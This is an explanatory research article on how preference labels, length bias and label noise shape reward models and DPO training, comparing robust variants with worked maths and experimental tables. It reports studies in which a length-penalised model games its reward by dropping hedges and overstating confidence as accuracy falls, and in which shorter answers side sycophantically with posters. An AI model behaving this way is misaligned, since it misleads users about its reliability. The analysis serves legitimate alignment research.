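Developers can try to remove length bias at several stages. They can tell raters to break ties in favour of brevity, as HelpSteer2 did, adjust the reward model after training, or subtract a penalty from the reward model's score for each token. Whichever they choose, the language model will still be trained to raise its score, and it may do so through another feature the reward model favours.

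Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with a small Llama model. They trained it against an existing reward model and subtracted a length penalty from each score:

adjusted score = original score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They tried λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 56% to 41%. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, which suggests that the penalty did.

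One likely reason is that removing a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" shortens an answer, which reduces the length penalty. Reward models also tend to score an answer higher without the hedge. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy at picking correct answers fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

The shift towards confidence may not explain all of the damage, because stated confidence rose only slightly while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The penalty may also have been too strong, so that shorter answers left the model less room to work through the questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought that the penalty had worked.

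A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts by users whom others had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, the researchers found no reliable change in sycophancy.

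These side effects are hard to detect by testing the reward model alone. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects. The trained model will write new answers, and the features that matter may be related differently in those answers than in the test set.

Across all the answers in one test, a published method that adjusts scores for length reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure combines answers to different prompts, and some prompts need longer answers. When a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, only the comparison within that prompt matters. Among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models favoured shorter ones after the adjustment, and in three of those four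 the correlation between length and score was stronger than before.

Fein and colleagues instead calculated the average difference between a reward model's internal activity on verbose and concise versions of correct answers, then removed that component when the model scored new answers. This narrowed the gap both for the older model that favoured padding and for newer ones that penalised it. When Lamparth and colleagues later used the corrected models to choose among several answers, the chosen answers were better for four of the five reward models but worse for the fifth.

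Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had shifted to another feature. Twelve reported better results after training or selection but didn't track the other features needed to rule this out. The researchers recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different starting models or select among their answers, then measuring length, stated confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the results. Even then, the bias may have moved to a feature that nobody measured.

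## How a preference label enters the gradient

Preference labels change a model through the gradient, which measures how much a tiny increase in each of the model's parameters (the numbers it learns) would change the loss. Training takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, then repeats with more pairs. A label affects only the direction and size of a step, so a careful judgment and a careless click can have the same effect. Over many labels, random mistakes largely cancel, while a bias that raters share accumulates.

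### The push from one label

Reward models and DPO both use the loss L = −log σ(m), where m is the margin of the chosen answer over the rejected one. The slope of σ(m) is σ(m)σ(−m), so the chain rule gives

dL/dm = −σ(m)σ(−m) / σ(m) = −σ(−m)

The minus sign means that a larger margin lowers the loss. Training therefore pushes the margin up, with a weight of σ(−m). To find the effect on the parameters, multiply this weight by the gradient of the margin, ∇m:

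- Reward model: ∇m = ∇r(x, y_c) − ∇r(x, y_r)
- DPO: ∇m = β [∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x)]

The reference model is missing from the DPO line because it stays fixed during training.

The weight is 1/2 at a margin of zero, 0.27 at 1 and 0.05 at 3, so a pair contributes less to the gradient once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin. At −1, where the model's ranking is the opposite of the label, the weight is 0.73, and it approaches 1 as the margin becomes more negative. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

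Every pair starts DPO with a weight of 1/2, even if the model was far more likely to write the rejected answer, because the margin only measures change since training began. Suppose the rejected answer was originally 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one. With β at 0.1, the two become equally likely when the margin reaches 0.1 × ln(1,000), or about 0.69, and the weight has fallen to 1/3. A reward model's margins don't have to start at zero, because its new output layer can begin with arbitrary values.

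Both versions of ∇m are differences, so whatever the two answers share cancels out. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu et al., 2026) gives the example of a programming task that asks for the largest number in a list. If the rejected answer returns the smallest number, the pair teaches the model to choose the maximum over the minimum. If the rejected answer returns the maximum but never anything below zero, the pair only teaches the model to remove the lower limit of zero.

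Raising the margin does not always make the chosen answer more likely. Write g_c and g_r for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small DPO step on one pair, the log-probability of the chosen answer changes in proportion to

g_c · g_c − g_c · g_r

If the two answers have much in common and the rejected one has the larger gradient, the second term can exceed the first. The chosen answer then becomes less likely, and the rejected answer falls even further. Lambert describes this as a known weakness of DPO and mentions a suggestion that the lost probability goes to answers outside the training data. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected answers less likely rather than by making chosen ones more likely.

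When developers use strength ratings, the ratings change the weight. The best-performing version of the loss in HelpSteer2-Preference multiplies the standard loss by 1, 2 or 3, so at a margin of zero a "much better" label gets three times the weight of a "slightly better" one. Another version subtracts the strength from the margin, which gives much closer initial weights of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95.

### Why a wrong label keeps its weight

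A mislabelled pair trains the model to prefer the worse response. In DPO, it starts with the same gradient weight as any other pair. As the model learns from correctly labelled pairs, it comes to rank the two responses in the opposite order to the label, and the mislabelled pair's weight grows.

Suppose the model has learned to favour the better answer by a margin of 2. A correct label now has a weight of 0.12 and a wrong one 0.88, so one wrong label pushes as hard as about seven correct ones. If 10% of the labels on such pairs are wrong, the two groups balance when

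0.9 σ(−m) = 0.1 σ(m)

which gives a margin of log 9, or 2.2. The model still ranks the answers correctly, but nine correct labels for every wrong one cannot push it any further.

A large weight can therefore mean that the model has something to learn or that the label is wrong. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue that pairs with a gap near zero give the strongest learning signal. They acknowledge that this holds only if negative gaps are excluded, since the weight keeps rising below zero. Their method nonetheless ranks pairs from the lowest gap upwards, including negative gaps, so the pairs whose labels most contradict the scoring model's implicit rewards come first.

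*ROPO* (2024) adds a term proportional to σ(−m) to the DPO loss to limit the influence of doubtful labels. The term's gradient weight is σ(m)σ(−m), which is highest at a margin of zero and falls towards zero when the model strongly ranks the pair opposite to the label. The DPO term still gives such labels a large weight, so the protection depends on the balance between the two terms. Reducing the weight of disputed labels also reduces the influence of correct labels on pairs that the model gets badly wrong.

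### Where learning settles when raters disagree

When raters disagree, it is easier to fix the direction of the margin. Let m be the margin of answer A over answer B, whichever one a rater chooses, and let p be the share of raters who prefer A. A label for A pushes the margin up by 1 − σ(m), and a label for B pushes it down by σ(m). The expected push from one random rater is

p(1 − σ(m)) − (1 − p)σ(m) = p − σ(m)

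The variance of the push is p(1 − p), whatever the margin. The expected push is zero when σ(m) = p, so with enough labels the margin settles at

m = log(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.6, the gradients from labels for A and B cancel on average when the margin is 0.405. At that margin, the model predicts the preference share exactly. This assumes that a single pair's margin can move freely. In practice, all pairs share the same parameters, so labels on one pair also move the margins of others.

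In DPO, a modest resting margin can still mean a large change in behaviour. At the resting point, the ratio between the probabilities of A and B has grown by a factor of

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β at 0.1 and p at 0.6, the factor is 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that was originally equally likely to write either answer now writes A about 58 times as often as B. This is useful when the minority is mistaken. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people hold, which a model should know about but not assert in half of its answers. But on a contested pair, the same amplification almost eliminates an answer that 40% of raters prefer.

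Many datasets keep only one verdict per pair, often the majority's. If training repeats that verdict, the expected push is 1 − σ(m), which is positive at every margin, so the margin grows without limit, although ever more slowly. A 60% majority has the same target as a unanimous vote. A model with enough capacity to memorise individual pairs can follow this push on each one, but if it can only learn patterns that many pairs share, dissenting verdicts on similar pairs limit how far the margin grows.

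Majority voting still exaggerates the preference in that case. When p is 0.6, the majority of three raters favours A 64.8% of the time, which raises the resting margin from 0.405 to 0.61. With more raters per pair, the majority verdict becomes more predictable and the exaggeration grows.

Other losses set a finite target even when there is only one label. IPO, a variant of DPO, penalises the squared distance between the margin and a fixed value. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains a reward model, then trains the language model to reproduce the differences between the reward model's scores. This replaces the binary label with a number, but the number's accuracy depends on the reward model, which also learned from noisy preferences.

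### How many labels it takes to find the direction

The expected push can be small compared with the variation between labels. At a margin of zero, the expected push is p − 1/2 and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Averaging n independent labels divides the standard deviation by √n, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

√n (p − 1/2) / √(p(1 − p))

A ratio of 2 is a reasonable threshold, since with many labels the average then points the wrong way only about 2% of the time. Setting the ratio to 2 and solving for n gives

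n = 4p(1 − p) / (p − 1/2)²

This comes to 96 labels when 60% of raters prefer A, 12 when 75% do and 1 when 95% do. The 96 labels could each come from a different pair, as long as the pairs all differ in the same respect, such as whether an answer includes an example, and raters favour the example to the same degree each time.

The calculation is only about finding the right direction. Statisticians use Fisher information for the separate question of how precisely a label measures the size of a preference.

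### What random flips cost

Now suppose that some labels are flipped at random. If each label has a probability ε of being the opposite of what the rater would have chosen on reflection, the share of labels that favour A becomes

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides shows what happens to the signal:

p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

If 20% of the labels are flipped, 60% of the signal remains. The gradient still points in the same direction, and the model would learn the reverse of what raters prefer only if more than 50% of the labels were flipped. But the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the remaining signal, so near-even pairs need about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels as they would without flips.

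| Share who prefer A | Two raters agree (no flips) | Labels needed, no flips | Labels needed, 20% flips | Resting margin, no flips | Resting margin, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 96 | 274 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 12 | 41 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 1 | 10 | 2.94 | 1.21 |

Flips raise the requirement proportionally more for clear pairs. At 95%, they shrink the signal and add variance to labels that had very little, so the requirement rises about tenfold. It is still far lower than for a near-even pair without flips.

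When sides are randomised, position bias has the same effect as flipped labels. For a 60% preference, a bias of b = 2 reduces the signal as much as a flip rate of about 29%.

*ROPO* cites studies that found noise levels of 20% to 40% in preference data. These figures need careful interpretation because raters also typically disagree on 20% to 40% of pairs, and a disagreement rate is higher than the flip rate that produces it. If every pair had one right answer and two raters each erred independently with probability ε, they would disagree on 2ε(1 − ε) of pairs. Disagreement of 20% to 40% would correspond to flip rates of 11% to 28%. The true flip rate would be even lower if some of the disagreement came from contested pairs.

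### Why a shared bias does not average out

Random label flips don't systematically favor any feature of an answer. A flip is as likely to help a long answer as a short one, so across many pairs the effects on the weight the model gives to length tend to cancel. The effects of a length bias add up because it pushes that weight in the same direction every time.

Take pairs in which the two answers are equally good but one is longer. If raters have no length bias, each label pushes the model's preference for length up or down by 1/2 at random. If they choose the longer answer 55% of the time, the average push is 0.05 upwards. These are the total pushes, with one standard deviation either way, if the margin stays near zero:

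| Labels | Random choices | 55% choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 ± 5 | 5 ± 5 |
| 10,000 | 0 ± 50 | 500 ± 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 ± 500 | 50,000 ± 500 |

The bias grows in direct proportion to the number of labels, while the noise grows with the square root of that number. The bias is as large as the noise with 100 labels and 100 times as large with a million, so a model trained on more labels from the same population learns the bias more reliably.

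Unbiased raters can also push a model towards longer answers for a while. When the better answer happens to be longer, ∇m reflects both the better content and the extra length, so the update reinforces both. Pairs of equally good answers can correct this, because unbiased raters choose the shorter one half the time, which reduces an excessive preference for length. If the raters share a length bias, they choose the longer answer in those pairs more than half the time, and part of the preference remains.

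Adding random flips does not remove the bias either. With 20% flips, the 55% preference for length becomes 53%, but the preference for better content shrinks toward 50% by the same factor.

### Conservative and robust DPO

Two modified losses include a flip rate ε, a single number between 0 and 0.5 used for every pair. Both combine the ordinary loss with the loss for the opposite label.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit to Mitchell, takes a weighted average of the two:

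L_cDPO = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

As before, m is the margin of the answer that the label favours. The weight on the push becomes σ(−m) − ε, which reaches zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε. If ε is 0.2, the margin of a pair with one fixed label therefore settles at 1.39 instead of growing without limit, and above that point the loss pulls it back down. The fine-tuning library torchtune includes code for this loss.

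cDPO limits overconfidence but does not undo the flips. If 60% of raters prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, 56% of the labels favour A. cDPO then treats each label as only 80% reliable, which moves the target for σ(m) from 0.56 to 0.536. The signal shrinks by 1 − 2ε twice, once because of the flips and once because of the loss.

The same formula can train on a soft label if 1 − ε is replaced with the share of raters who chose A. Training then moves the margin toward the value at which the model's prediction matches that share. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) objects that when raters are evenly split, this loss still forces the model to score the two answers equally, even though either answer would be acceptable.

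Robust DPO (rDPO), the method that Chowdhury and colleagues propose, subtracts the opposite loss instead of adding it, then rescales:

L_rDPO = [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

The weight is σ(−m) + ε / (1 − 2ε). With ε at 0.2, the second term adds 1/3 to every weight, including those of wrong labels. A flipped label therefore does more harm than in ordinary DPO, but correct labels also get more weight and outnumber the flipped ones. If ε equals the true flip rate, the loss averaged over possible flips equals the loss on clean labels. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the same correction works for reward models.

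The cost is extra variance. With clean labels, the push has variance p(1 − p). With flipped labels and rDPO, it has variance

p(1 − p) + ε(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)²

The second term is 0.14 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.44 at 20% and 6 at 40%, while the first can never exceed 0.25. These are the results for a 60% preference, with 20% flips in all but the first row:

| Loss and labels | Expected push at m = 0 | Variance | Resting margin | Labels for a ratio of 2 |
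|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.100 | 0.240 | 0.405 | 96 |
| DPO, flipped labels | 0.060 | 0.246 | 0.241 | 274 |
| cDPO, flipped labels | 0.036 | 0.089 | 0.144 | 274 |
| rDPO, flipped labels | 0.100 | 0.684 | 0.405 | 274 |

All three losses need the same 274 labels because, at a margin of zero, each weights all pairs equally (0.5 for DPO, 0.3 for cDPO and 0.83 for rDPO), so their first steps differ only in length. rDPO restores the right resting margin but recovers none of the information lost to flipped labels. This fits the theoretical result of Chowdhury and colleagues that, at a flip rate of ε, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many samples as DPO needs with clean data, or about 25 times as many when ε is 40%.

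rDPO also depends on averaging over many labels. Its weight never falls below ε / (1 − 2ε), so on a pair with one fixed label the push never fades, and the loss has no lower limit. A model that can memorise individual pairs could drive their margins up much faster than with ordinary DPO. The guarantees that Chowdhury and colleagues prove assume that the parameters stay within fixed bounds, which rules this out.

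### When the flip rate is wrong or varies

Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the developer knows the flip rate ε, but say that in practice they tune it by testing different values. A developer cannot work out ε from the labels alone. If 56% of labels favour A, it could be that 56% of raters prefer A and no labels are flipped, that 60% prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, or that all raters prefer A and 44% of labels are flipped. A developer who treats all disagreement as error will choose a high ε and turn a contested pair into a nearly unanimous one.

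Setting ε too high is particularly risky on clear pairs. If the labels are clean and 95% favour A, rDPO with ε at 0.1 gives σ(m) a target of (0.95 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 1.06. No probability can exceed 1, so the margin again has no finite optimum. This happens on any pair where the share of dissenting labels is below the assumed flip rate.

The correction also requires label flips to be independent and equally likely in both directions. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes rDPO as unbiased only under this assumption. Length bias violates it by flipping labels from short answers to long ones more often than the reverse. rDPO would then scale up the bias along with the genuine preference.

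Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that a fixed flip rate is unrealistic because some pairs are harder to judge than others. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate ε for each pair from the lengths of the answers, how predictable the language model finds them and the scores it implicitly gives them. It then fits the probability of the label after a possible flip:

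L_FA-DPO = −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + ε σ(−m)]

This changes which labels push hardest. The table gives the weights when ε is 0.2:

| Margin in favour of the label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

When the model's implicit scores strongly contradict a label, FA-DPO gives that label little weight, while the other three losses give it their largest weight. If the estimated ε for a pair exceeds 0.5, FA-DPO reverses the direction of the update, as if the label were wrong. This helps if the model's scores are right. But those scores come from the model being trained, so its current preferences partly determine how much each label counts, and FA-DPO may discount the labels that would have corrected the model. Xu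 and colleagues start with a warm-up phase that fits the flip estimates, because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise noisy labels.

FA-DPO assumes that raters first form a true preference, which something external, such as distraction or tampering, may then flip. It estimates how likely a flip is from inputs that are the same whichever answer the rater chose. For length, these inputs are the average length of the two answers and the absolute difference between their lengths. The method can therefore learn that raters make more mistakes when the answers are long or differ in length, but not that those mistakes favour the longer answer.

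## What happens to training when labels are wrong

Researchers can measure the damage from wrong labels by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a known share of pairs, training a model on the altered data and comparing it with a model trained on the original labels. Random swaps shrink a reward model's margins sooner than they reduce its accuracy, and they make DPO gradually worse. Swaps that depend on a feature of the answers, such as length, can do much more harm than random swaps at the same rate.

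### Random swaps in reward models

Wu trained two reward models, one built on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one on Gemma 2 (2 billion), on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels at random and repeated each condition five times for DeBERTa and three times for Gemma. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

The average margin on the test pairs fell as the share of swapped labels rose. According to a curve fitted to the results, the margin halved with 16.3% of labels swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy, the share of test pairs on which it scored the chosen answer higher, stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels swapped. It fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

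Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged. That is fair at 10%, but less so at 30%, because a model that guesses already scores 50%. In all, DeBERTa had only 17.4 percentage points to lose:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Share of the lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 14% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 100% |

The same caution applies to an earlier paper, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), which called its four datasets extremely noise invariant. Its reward models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy when 30% of labels were flipped. But guessing is right on half of pairs, so if a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing achieves 71% of that. A model that keeps 79% is right on about 55% of pairs and has lost roughly three quarters of its lead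 over guessing.

That weakest result came from Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, the dataset Wu used. A 350-million-parameter model kept 89% on the same data. Wu suggests that larger reward models may tolerate more corruption, because Gemma's margin halved later than DeBERTa's. Shen and colleagues' results make this doubtful, although the chat version of Llama 2 7B kept 93%.

### Why accuracy can hold while the margin falls

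Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while the margin also depends on how far apart the scores are. In theory, randomly flipping fewer than half the labels shrinks every margin at which training settles but doesn't change its sign, so the model still ranks the same answer first.

The resting margins also predict that flipping about 25% of labels should halve the margin for a pair with a 60% preference. The figure falls to about 23% for a 75% preference and 15% for a 95% preference, and it can never exceed 25%. DeBERTa's 16.3% fits this prediction, but Gemma's 32.6% is too high. Gemma trained for only one pass through the data and may not have reached its resting margins. Common optimisers also rescale the gradient, which can partly make up for a weaker signal. The fitted curve may be slightly off too, because it is based on only five swap rates.

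As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities shrank toward 50%. This made some models better calibrated. On UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels come from a language model's scores, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when they flipped 30% of the labels. The model trained on the original labels had been overconfident, so a smaller margin is not always a sign of damage.

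Uniform shrinkage would also be easy to correct. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged, and a developer could compensate by halving β, the penalty for straying from the reference model. The lasting harm comes from changed rankings. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, and with 30% swapped, it ranked 20.4% differently. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points at the 10% level, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would also appear between two models trained on the original labels with different random seeds.

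The correlation between scores and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. With 50% swapped, scores were much smaller, but their rank correlation with length was 0.39. Labels with 50% swapped favour neither long nor short answers, so the preference for longer answers must come from the underlying language model or the training process.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also found damage from wrong labels that accuracy did not show. Its labels recorded which of two pairs of responses had the larger difference in quality. Randomly flipping these labels made the margins of a Llama 3.2 3B model match the true differences less closely, yet the accuracy of one version rose slightly.

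A falling margin can therefore reveal bad labels before accuracy does, but only when compared with the margin of a model trained on good labels. This is because margins also depend on the model, the length of training and how clearly the answers differ. Wu could detect 10% corruption with a statistical test on several models trained on corrupted labels and several trained on uncorrupted ones, and 20% corruption with one model of each kind. A developer who suspects bad labels usually has no model trained on good labels for comparison.

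### What best-of-N selection showed

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Wu used this to test whether corrupted labels lead to worse answers. For each of 200 prompts, a Gemma 3n model wrote 64 answers. Reward models trained on the different sets of labels each picked one, and the reward model trained on the original labels graded the picks.

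Selecting answers with the uncorrupted reward model improved the grade by 0.335 over picking at random. The improvement shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so smaller margins alone could not have caused this decline. The corrupted models must have ranked the answers less well.

The corrupted models' own scores still rose as N increased, which Wu calls an illusion of optimisation. The same rise would happen with any scorer, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of 8, so a developer can't tell from a reward model's own scores whether the answers have improved.

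The same kind of model did both the picking and the grading, so the grading favoured the uncorrupted condition. That model agreed with the human labels on only about two thirds of the test pairs, so its grades are a rough guide to what people would prefer.

### DPO with random flips

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports an early test of DPO on a T5 model with 770 million parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts and hold helpful conversations. A larger reward model supplied the correct labels, so the researchers could set the error rate anywhere from 5% to 50%. They measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the same model before DPO.

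Each additional ten percentage points of label errors reduced the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The drop gets steeper because each increase removes a larger share of the remaining signal. Going from 10% to 20% errors removes a quarter of it, while going from 40% to 50% removes all of it. DPO improved the model even with 45% errors. A stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model did not generally help.

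Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a newer test with Qwen2.5-1.5B and about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. A reward model judged each trained model's answers against those from DPO on the original labels, so 50 means equally good:

| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
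| cDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The first three rows fit the theory. rDPO recovered only part of the lost performance, and cDPO, which weakens the signal further, did worse than plain DPO.

The other two methods treat each pair separately. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses a pair's margin to estimate whether its label is right, reversed or uninformative, then mixes the ordinary loss with a reversed loss and one that pulls the margin towards zero. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO gives full weight to labels that agree with the model or only mildly contradict it. It gives less weight to labels that contradict the model more strongly, and can reverse them.

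Even with 30% of their training labels flipped, both methods beat DPO trained on the original labels. But they also beat it when no labels were flipped, so some of their advantage doesn't come from correcting those errors. UltraFeedback may already contain wrong labels, or the judge may favour the answers these methods produce.

Neither method was good at finding the flipped labels. Luo and colleagues measured the share of each method's total correction that fell on flipped pairs. For PLC-DPO, this share equalled the flip rate, as it would if the corrections were random. For RW-DPO, it was 26% to 51%, about twice the share expected by chance, but the method flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels. It is unclear why both methods still perform so well with wrong labels when they miss most of them.

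Cho, Ahn and Yun also compared six methods on 80 prompts, again with Qwen2.5-1.5B. With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO won 62% of comparisons against DPO trained on the original labels, and ROPO won 57%. The other four methods won between 27% and 39%. With so few prompts, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. The test therefore can't separate the top two, but the drop for the other four is too large to be chance.

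### Errors on close and clear pairs

A wrong label should matter less when the two answers are almost equally good. Suppose the answers differ in a single quality, the differences follow a bell curve and every original label favours the better answer. At the start of training, each label pushes the model in proportion to the difference. The closest 30% of pairs supply only 7% of the total push, while the clearest 30% supply 58%. Swapping 30% of the labels would then leave these amounts of the original push:

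| Pairs swapped | Push remaining |
|---|---|
| Closest 30% | 86% |
| Random 30% | 40% |
| Clearest 30% | −17% |

Wu found the opposite. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. With the small-margin pairs swapped, DeBERTa ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the uncorrupted model, almost as many as after swapping half of all labels at random. With the large-margin pairs swapped, it ranked 23% differently, close to the 20% for random swaps at the same rate.

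Wu suggests that close pairs provide a disproportionate share of the learning signal. This is true of correct labels late in training, because a label's weight falls once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. But a wrong label on a clear pair has the largest weight, so swapping the labels on clear pairs should still do the most damage.

Wu does not specify how the margins used to rank the pairs were computed. They may have been the uncorrupted model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. The lowest 30% would then include many pairs where the model scored the rejected answer higher. Swapping those pairs would make the labels match the model's scores, which should strengthen its preferences instead of destroying them. The result therefore needs to be repeated with a documented ranking before anyone relies on it.

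Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in harm between random errors and errors concentrated on close pairs at the same overall error rate. But when Cho, Ahn and Yun replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose answers had equal scores, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. This suggests that arbitrary labels on ties also harm DPO.

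A simulation by Luo and colleagues shows that wrong labels on clear pairs can harm training. When they flipped 5% or 10% of labels, all on very clear pairs, the average error in the direction of DPO's learned preferences rose from 0.078 with correct labels to 0.150.

Errors on close pairs are also the hardest to find. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true margin m could not reliably tell from one label whether it had been flipped. If flipped and correct labels are equally likely, the best possible guess is wrong with probability

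1 / (1 + e^|m|)

Under a Bradley-Terry reward model, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the lower-scored response is 50% at a reward margin of zero, 27% at 1 and 5% at 3. A filter that flags labels with a low predicted probability will therefore mostly find errors on pairs where one response is clearly better.

### Flips that follow length

Methods that handle random flips can fail when the errors have a pattern. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, designed Dr. DPO to withstand randomly swapped pairs without an estimate of the flip rate. It multiplies each pair's usual DPO weight by a factor proportional to

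σ(m)^(1/β′)

The developer chooses the value of β′. Labels that contradict the model have a negative margin, so they count for less. With β′ at 1, the factor for a label with a margin of −2 is about a seventh of the factor for one with a margin of 2.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested Dr. DPO with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF. They flipped labels either at random or selectively to make the data favour shorter answers. They also tested their own method, GAPO, which temporarily shifts the model's parameters to lower the average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall most. The table gives accuracy in percent.

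| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

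When labels were flipped at random, Dr. DPO beat plain DPO at every rate. When they were flipped by length, it was well ahead at 10%, but from 20% onwards it fell below DPO and its accuracy was worse than guessing. One likely reason is that the model learned early to prefer short answers. Correct labels favouring longer answers would then have conflicted with this preference, so Dr. DPO gave them less weight, as if they were errors.

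Plain DPO was also far more sensitive to length flips than to random ones. Flipping 10% of labels by length reduced its accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 1.0 for random flips. The size of this gap is uncertain, since DPO's accuracy partly recovered when 20% of labels were flipped. GAPO did best overall, but it only matched DPO when 40% were flipped.

Xu and colleagues also made label flips depend on features of the answers, and found that accuracy can stay high while a model's answers get worse, or be close to chance while they improve. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on HH_Golden, a version of HH-RLHF in which the chosen and rejected answers differ more clearly. With 10% flips, accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but the model's win rate against its own earlier version dropped from 87% to 34%, which means DPO had made its answers worse. On UltraFeedback,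 40% flips reduced accuracy to 51.9%, yet the win rate was 64%, close to the 67% without flips. The two measures can differ because accuracy measures how the model ranks existing answers, while the win rate depends on the new answers it writes.

rDPO, the standard correction for random flips, did not reliably help. With 40% of labels flipped, it was less accurate than plain DPO in three of the four combinations of model and dataset that Xu and colleagues tested, although its win rate on HH_Golden was much higher (54% against 27%). Their own method, FA-DPO, kept accuracy above 98% on HH_Golden at every flip rate. The test suited FA-DPO well because they used a logistic function of the answers' features to decide which labels to flip, and FA-DPO fits a logistic function to predict flips. However, they gave FA-DPO only the length features, which made the task harder.

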